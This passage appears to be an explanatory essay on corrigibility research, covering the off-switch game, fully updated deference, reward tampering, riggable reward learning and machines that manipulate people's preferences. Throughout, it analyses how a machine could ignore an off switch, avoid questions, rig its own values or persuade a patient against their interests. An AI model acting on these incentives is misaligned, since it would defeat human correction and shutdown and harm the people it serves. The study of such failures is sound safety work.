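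Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at working out which action to propose. The loss in usefulness was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Deferring is not the same as learning

Deferring to people is no longer like getting free information once they can give misleading answers. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a software assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, she approves the booking 90% of the time, and it is then worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading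 with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

Suppose ε is 2%. If Alice says no, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob would lose nothing by hearing her answer before deciding, but would book the hotel whatever she said. Free information can't lower expected utility because the listener can ignore it. A machine that defers can't ignore the answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss.

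One could reply that Rob is right not to defer if his beliefs are reasonable. Alice's refusal probably reflects her preferences, but it might not, and she would lose much more by missing a hotel she would like than by staying in one she mildly dislikes. Neth accepts this but points out that Rob's beliefs might not be reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to make machines safe even if designers can't specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the machine's prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

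Neth also notes that the theorem about free information assumes a machine that maximises expected utility, and that machines built to be cautious may avoid information. The rules considered earlier differ on this. Suppose the patient errs 10% of the time. The worst values are −5 for acting, −0.5 for deferring and 0 for switching off, so a machine using maximin would switch itself off instead of asking the patient. The largest regrets are 5 for acting, 4 for switching off and 0.5 for deferring, so a machine using minimax regret would ask.

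### When each side knows something different

Even a perfectly rational person may know less about a machine's next action than the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

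| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code and should allow it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which the person again allows only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to run some code without asking, even though the person never makes a mistake.

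If the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could make the right decision in every case, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the machine knows. But in some of their games, the machine defers less under the best plan when the person gets more information but still doesn't know everything the machine knows, or when the two can exchange a limited amount of information. These changes never lower the average payoff.

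*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions that would guarantee that a machine that is learning a person's preferences shuts down whenever that person, if vigilant, would ask it to. Two of them are that the machine must have access to what the person has observed, and that the person must never request a shutdown when carrying on would be better. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but they would be hard to meet in a hospital ward.

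Repeating the game also changes the incentives. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a machine that has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. If it proposes the first and the person tells it to shut down, it learns that this action is bad but the other might be good, so it should stay on and propose the other in the next round. Freedman and Gleave show that giving the person a third answer, "wait", removes the problem in this game, because a person who still says "shut down" must think that neither action is worthwhile.

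They also point out that answering questions takes time and effort. When the machine in the patient's example is 99% sure of its proposal, asking gains at most 0.05 units, so it should act without asking if the patient's time and effort would outweigh that gain. Most people would find an assistant unbearable if it asked before picking up every mug. But the machine decides which questions are worth asking using the same beliefs that the questions are supposed to check.

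### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the original game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. Suppose the patient errs 10% of the time, but the patient's diaries would identify the correct candidate 95% of the time. Deferring to the patient is then worth 1.96, while following the diaries is worth 2.18.

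Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have developed this into an objection known as fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Once the machine learns their favourite colour, it no longer needs them.

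A less extreme example shows what happens to the incentive. Suppose the patient wants to live as long as possible under both of the machine's candidate utility functions, but wants to spend that time at home under one and in hospital under the other. The machine considers the two equally likely. Looking after the patient in the right place is worth 10, and in the wrong place 0. If someone switches the machine off, the family will take over and their care will be worth 7.

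| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess the place | 5 |
| Accept being switched off | 7 |
| Stay on, find out, then act | 10, minus the cost of finding out |

The machine will stay on and find out what the patient prefers, unless finding out reduces utility by more than 3. In that case it will hand over to the family rather than guess, which looks like deference. Suppose the patient really wants comfort, which neither candidate utility function includes. The machine will correctly learn whether the patient prefers home or hospital, and will then prolong the patient's life there against everyone's wishes.

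Leaving the machine with some uncertainty doesn't help. If it can't learn anything more, it will maximise its posterior mean utility, which is a single utility function like any other. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

Stuart Russell, who co-devised the off-switch game, replied that a machine should never be absolutely certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior gave the truth zero probability. He also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the machine should ask first unless it is sure that people would allow it, for instance because the action is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, which can be long before it is certain. According to the essay, the disagreement depends on whether the machine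 could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences and people would be unable to correct it.

Some defenders of the approach think the problem raised by this objection comes from a bad prior rather than from uncertainty. If one of the machine's candidates were correct, and the machine could achieve 10 where the family would achieve 7, staying on would be better by the patient's own standard. Parents don't leave for good because a furious toddler wants them to. A machine with a good prior would also have a strong incentive to learn before doing anything drastic. If it had a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years of study would take only a millionth of that time, and would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling what the machine achieved afterwards.

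Other researchers largely accept this diagnosis but find it less comforting. They wanted an off switch because they don't know how to write a prior, or a model of human behaviour, that would lead to the right utility function even with unlimited data. They would still have to do this for a machine that is uncertain about preferences. The machine's uncertainty may still be useful while it has a lot left to learn, and better research on human error might keep improving the models in the meantime.

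These positions are compatible, because the first concerns a machine with a good prior and the second concerns what protects people from a bad one. The two sides still disagree about how good the prior has to be. Russell suggested that if the closest candidate differed from the truth by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they could get unaided. That is true if the 0.1% measures the loss under the best plan. But two utility functions can assign similar values to ordinary situations and different values to the unusual ones that a powerful machine could bring about. Yudkowsky expects any rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. Neither side offers a way to measure how far a candidate is from the truth.

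### When the prior or the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey. In its example, the machine chooses between a safe path and a risky one whose value depends on an unknown fact about the person's preferences. With probability 0.1, the machine's reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus.

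| | If the fact is false | If the fact is true |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Risky path, correct value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, as the faulty machine computes it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's preferences and updates on their instructions, but it ranks the risky path first either way. The fact is true half the time, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions the person gives. An off switch partway along the risky path makes no difference, because the faulty machine expects to gain by continuing and so ignores the switch.

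Carey notes that a wrong prior would have the same effect. The theorems about deference don't apply to such cases because they assume that the machine's posterior is correct, given what it has observed.

A wrong model of the person can also lead the machine not to defer when it should. If the patient errs 5% of the time but the machine estimates 50%, it will operate without asking, which is worth 0.4, when deferring would be worth 2.18. The opposite mistake does much less harm here. If the patient errs half the time and the machine expects no errors, it will defer, which is worth 0.2, when operating without asking would be worth 0.4.

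A machine could overestimate human error for several reasons. Benavoli and colleagues proved that when people are forced to choose between options they can't rank, their choices can look like random mistakes. Gleave gives the example of a machine that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. Repeating the request won't help if the machine interprets it the same way each time.

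Designers could instead program the machine to obey a shutdown instruction whatever it believes. In Carey's game, this lets the person achieve an average of 0.9, by telling the machine to take the safe path and shutting it down if it takes the risky one. But the faulty machine will take a route on which nobody can shut it down if that route leads to the same goal. A large reward for shutting down would make even a machine without the fault shut itself down. Carey also considers a reward exactly equal to what the machine would have gained by carrying on. Whether the machine avoids the switch then depends on trivial advantages and disadvantages, such as whether it could reuse the switch's parts.

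Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The machine would compare its options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and consider everything else only to break ties. No amount of confidence about the patient's preferences could then outweigh an order to stop. But when the machine is uncertain whether its options will comply, it would have to accept any loss to the patient to make compliance even slightly more probable. A person who gives some credence to a theory with infinite stakes has the same problem.

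## Can a learner gain by influencing what it learns?

A machine that manages the patient's care could ask the oldest friend whether u1 or u2 is correct. It might also influence the answer, for instance by paying the friend to say "u1". Suppose the machine will use whichever utility function the friend names, and scores its plans by the function it will end up with. If it pays for the answer "u1", it will choose surgery and score that plan at 10. But a paid answer contains no information about the patient, so the probability of u1 is still 0.6 and surgery is still worth 6 on average.

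| Plan | Scored by the function the machine ends up with | Scored by the present posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Choose without asking | 6 | 6 |
| Ask honestly | 7.2 | **7.2** |
| Arrange the answer "u1" | **10** | 6 |

The machine would arrange the answer even if this did some harm. If the payment left the patient 1 unit worse off under both candidates, the machine would still expect a utility of 9. The patient would get surgery worth 9 under u1 and −1 under u2. The machine could instead have chosen surgery without asking, which would have been worth 10 under u1 and 0 under u2.

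### Why correct updating removes the incentive

A machine has no reason to arrange the answer if it treats the answer as evidence about a fact. A friend who knows the truth will raise the probability of u1 to 1 with probability 0.6 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6, the same as before. For a friend who is right 80% of the time, the average is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273, which is also 0.6. In general, for possible answers o,

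Σ P(o)·P(u1 | o) = Σ P(u1 and o) = P(u1)

The machine can therefore expect to become better informed, but not more confident in u1. A friend paid to say "u1" would say it whichever function was correct, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior equals the prior.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this fact to stop machines from tampering with their rewards. A clever enough chess program that maximises a reward signal could alter its sensor to report a win every time. The paper instead treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This is not enough, because a machine that assumes every reward is accurate will still tamper. The paper therefore allows an action only if the machine's prediction of what the sensor will report matches what it would predict for an accurate sensor, given its beliefs about the utility function.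 Paying the friend fails this test because the machine would be certain of hearing "u1", when its beliefs about the patient imply a 60% chance.

The machine can still learn under this rule. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing milk should. The designers don't have to list every form of tampering, but they must supply a prior over utility functions that matches the machine's predictions of honest rewards. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that reliably.

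### Refusing to ask

A machine can also steer its learning by avoiding a question. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a machine that assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can ask which function is correct before acting. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it should ask.

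Suppose instead that the machine judges its later choices by its present values. A cake then counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, even after someone has told it which is right. Asking is worth the average, 1, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by choosing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask.

A subtler error can occur even if the machine judges later choices by its later values. Suppose it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", but it stays evenly split between cake and death until somebody says so. If it asks, it can produce one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths, worth 1.5 under its split values, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have preferred to ask.

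Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, is to require that no action change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. A machine that knows it would hear "cake" must already believe "cake". Armstrong shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the machine will be able to make either three cakes and one death or the reverse, choosing only one kind, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without further advice it will make three of the easier kind, for an expected value of 1.5. If it expects to hear that the harder option is the moral one, it will avoid the conversation, because afterwards it would make only one item, with a value of 1. This behavior meets the requirement, because the probability of "cake" is 0.5 whether the machine listens or not. The requirement must therefore also hold conditionally on any fact, such as the fact that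 deaths are easier to produce. Armstrong doubts that anyone yet knows how to build such a machine, and suspects that the full condition may be too strong to be useful.

An alternative is to let the machine's utility function change and compensate it for the change. When it switches from u to v, its new utility function becomes

v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it doesn't)

If the machine expects 10 from serving u1 and 3 from serving u2, the switch subtracts 3 and adds 10, so the machine expects 10 either way and has no reason to resist or encourage the switch. But it also has no reason to prepare for it, so just beforehand it would use up all the patient's painkillers for a trivial gain under u1. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference, and also mentions the risk that the machine might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

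### Learning that cannot be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into two definitions. They describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule gives the probability of each reward function in each possible world w, so that

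P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w)·P(w | h)

The learner's actions can then affect what it knows about the world but not which reward function is correct in it. The process is unriggable if the average reward function the learner ends up with is the same whatever it does.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career a parent recommends, and the child asks only one parent. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child gets the same answer from either one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a reward function by choosing a parent. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the reward by 1 under both functions, since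 9 is still more than 1.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent determines the child's reward function when the two would disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose the machine can either ask the friend or toss a weighted coin that names u1 with probability 0.6, and will then serve whichever function it gets. Both methods produce the same average function, and the machine expects 7.2 from each, so it would toss the coin if that were slightly easier. But the coin has no connection with the patient, so tossing it is really worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which a coin decides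 whether a program plays chess as white or black, and the program is supposed to win for that side. If the program can first reverse which result it is rewarded for, it will, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process, one can describe a larger set of possible worlds and an uninfluenceable process that leads to the same behaviour. The reward functions in this new description can be odd. When both parents would say "banker", for example, the child's function becomes 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's. So the theorem shows that the learner's behaviour is coherent, but not that it serves anything its designers intended.

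Armstrong and colleagues repair influenceable learning processes by defining the correct reward function in a way the learner can't affect. If a machine is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own and put that in. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing a new one achieves nothing. They tested the repair on a small grid where the learner could collect money or a stethoscope, lost 0.1 reward per step, and had to walk to a parent to ask which to collect. The repaired learner took the mother's answer as correct, and the researchers scored both it and the unrepaired learner by that standard.

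| What the learner knows about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Repaired learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | **9.9** |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | **0.9** |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | **5.0** |
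| They agree, but on either answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The repair requires designers to decide in advance whose answer counts and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable. If designers discovered that the mother had misunderstood the question, they would want to correct the process, but their ability to correct it gives the machine something to manipulate.

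### Treating one's own choice as evidence

People who are unsure of their own values can learn about them from what they choose, and this can distort the choice. The essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* illustrates this with robots that can't inspect their own utility functions. Half of the robots enjoy smoking and get a utility of 10 from it, while the others get −1. Being destroyed has a utility of −100 for every robot. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the robots that enjoy smoking, whether or not they smoke.

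Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. Smoking has no effect on the hunter, so robots that enjoy it should smoke. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what is probably true if the agent performs it, and smoking is a sign of being on the list. Suppose robots that dislike smoking still smoke by accident in 1% of their decisions. Under evidential decision theory, robots that enjoy smoking will then smoke in only about 1.5% of theirs. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being on the list, against about 50% for one that doesn't. This extra risk exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking, even though refusing to smoke doesn't make any robot safer.

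One reader of the essay blames an inconsistent calculation. A robot that enjoys smoking uses its choice to estimate whether it enjoys smoking, but values smoking at 10 even in the hypothetical case where it doesn't enjoy it. If it used −1 for that case, robots that enjoy smoking and robots that don't would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of whether a robot enjoys smoking.

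The same reader gives a case that seems to count against causal decision theory. Smoking is now worth 10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter will destroy it and −90 if it will survive and fall ill. Smoking is worth −100 to everyone else, and not smoking is worth 0. A causal reasoner that is a smoke-lover, but thinks there is only an even chance that it is one, calculates −40 for smoking and refrains. An evidential reasoner notices that only a smoke-lover would ever smoke, infers that the hunter is coming, smokes, and gets 10. Another reader replies that refraining is right for a robot that really can't introspect, since it would otherwise be using information it isn't supposed to have.

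The dispute also affects the idea that each option has a correct value. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that if options have objective values, evidential decision theory sometimes forbids an option even though the agent is certain it has the highest value. They disagree about what to conclude, and one of them is inclined to give up objective values.

The proxy can avoid this puzzle, because choosing surgery for someone else is no evidence that the patient would want it. A patient making the choice could be tempted to have surgery to avoid discovering that they prefer comfort, but surgery won't remove that preference if they already have it.

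### When the learner changes the person

Choosing sometimes changes what people value. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Questions can have a similar effect. People view a treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the probabilities are the same. A machine that asks an undecided patient about surgery may therefore help create the preference it records.

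The theorem that free evidence can't lower expected utility doesn't cover this case because, as London and Mohseni note, it assumes that the agent's acts don't affect the state of the world the agent is uncertain about.

Suppose a conscious patient has u2 and would choose rest, but the machine could persuade the patient to adopt u1 and then arrange surgery. This would lower the value of the outcome from 3 to 0 by the patient's original preferences, but raise it from 3 to 10 by the new ones. The machine's final belief that the patient has u1 would be correct, so nothing in its evidence would look false. Whether the machine gains depends on which preferences its designers told it to serve.

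*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers. It assumes that the designers already know every set of preferences the person might come to have and how each action would change those preferences, so the remaining difficulties do not come from ignorance about the person.

| Preferences that count | What the rule gives up |
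|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Protection against changes that make the person easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | Any say for the person's earlier self |
| Those held at the start | The person's freedom to change their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | Improvements that the machine could help to bring about |
| Those held at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Most useful actions, in many cases |
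| Those held now, ignoring all later effects | Long-term planning |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Neutrality about which preferences are right |
| All of them, each compared with doing nothing | Any action to which one of them objects |

A machine that serves the preferences a person holds at each moment can gain by manipulating them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one +100. Over three rounds the ratings total +100, so a machine that maximises the total shows him the theories. Recommender systems that maximise clicks have roughly this objective. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished responses is closer to serving their final preferences, and it can reward flattery.

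A rule that serves the person's original preferences is uninfluenceable, because the past is fixed, but the machine can still change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet. If he becomes one, he will hate it and value it at −10 per round. The machine will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he no longer wants to be a poet. A rule based on the preferences he would have had without the machine gives the same result, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

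Ignoring the future doesn't remove the incentive either. A short-sighted system chooses clickbait because it gets the most immediate attention, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because it makes people trust later recommendations less. But planning ahead also makes slow persuasion worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences. They prove that if permanently changing the person's preferences raises the average reward per round, a machine that serves whatever preferences the person has at each moment will change them once it plans far enough ahead.

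The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then rules out a plan if another allowed plan is better under some of those preferences and no worse under the rest. The rule doesn't need a common scale. If doing nothing means that the patient rests, which is worth 3 under both functions, surgery and the drug both fail, because under u2 surgery is worth 0 and the drug is worth 2. If doing nothing instead leaves the patient untreated, which is worth 1 under both functions, surgery still fails, but the drug and rest both pass, and the rule doesn't choose between them.

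Kanwal and Tran consider this too conservative because it may often recommend doing nothing. They accept that machines will influence people and propose to limit how. The machine would maximise its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to limits on the conflict it causes between short-term wants and deeper values, on how much the person later regrets the result, and on manipulation. Someone has to set each limit, and the limits on conflict and regret would do little to protect the patient in the example. Once persuaded, the patient might feel no inner conflict and be glad to have had surgery. The protection would then have to come from the limit on manipulation, which requires a standard for acceptable influence.

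The numbers alone can't supply that standard. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe both influence that seems sinister and influence that seems welcome. Bob's figures would fit a patient who dreads physiotherapy and comes to value it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know how a preference changed before they can decide whether an AI system should follow it. If a patient comes to want surgery after talking to people who have had it, the machine should probably serve the new preference, but it probably shouldn't if the patient wants surgery because the machine never mentioned the pain. Both cases could produce the same answers before and after the change, so a machine that kept only the answers couldn't tell them apart.
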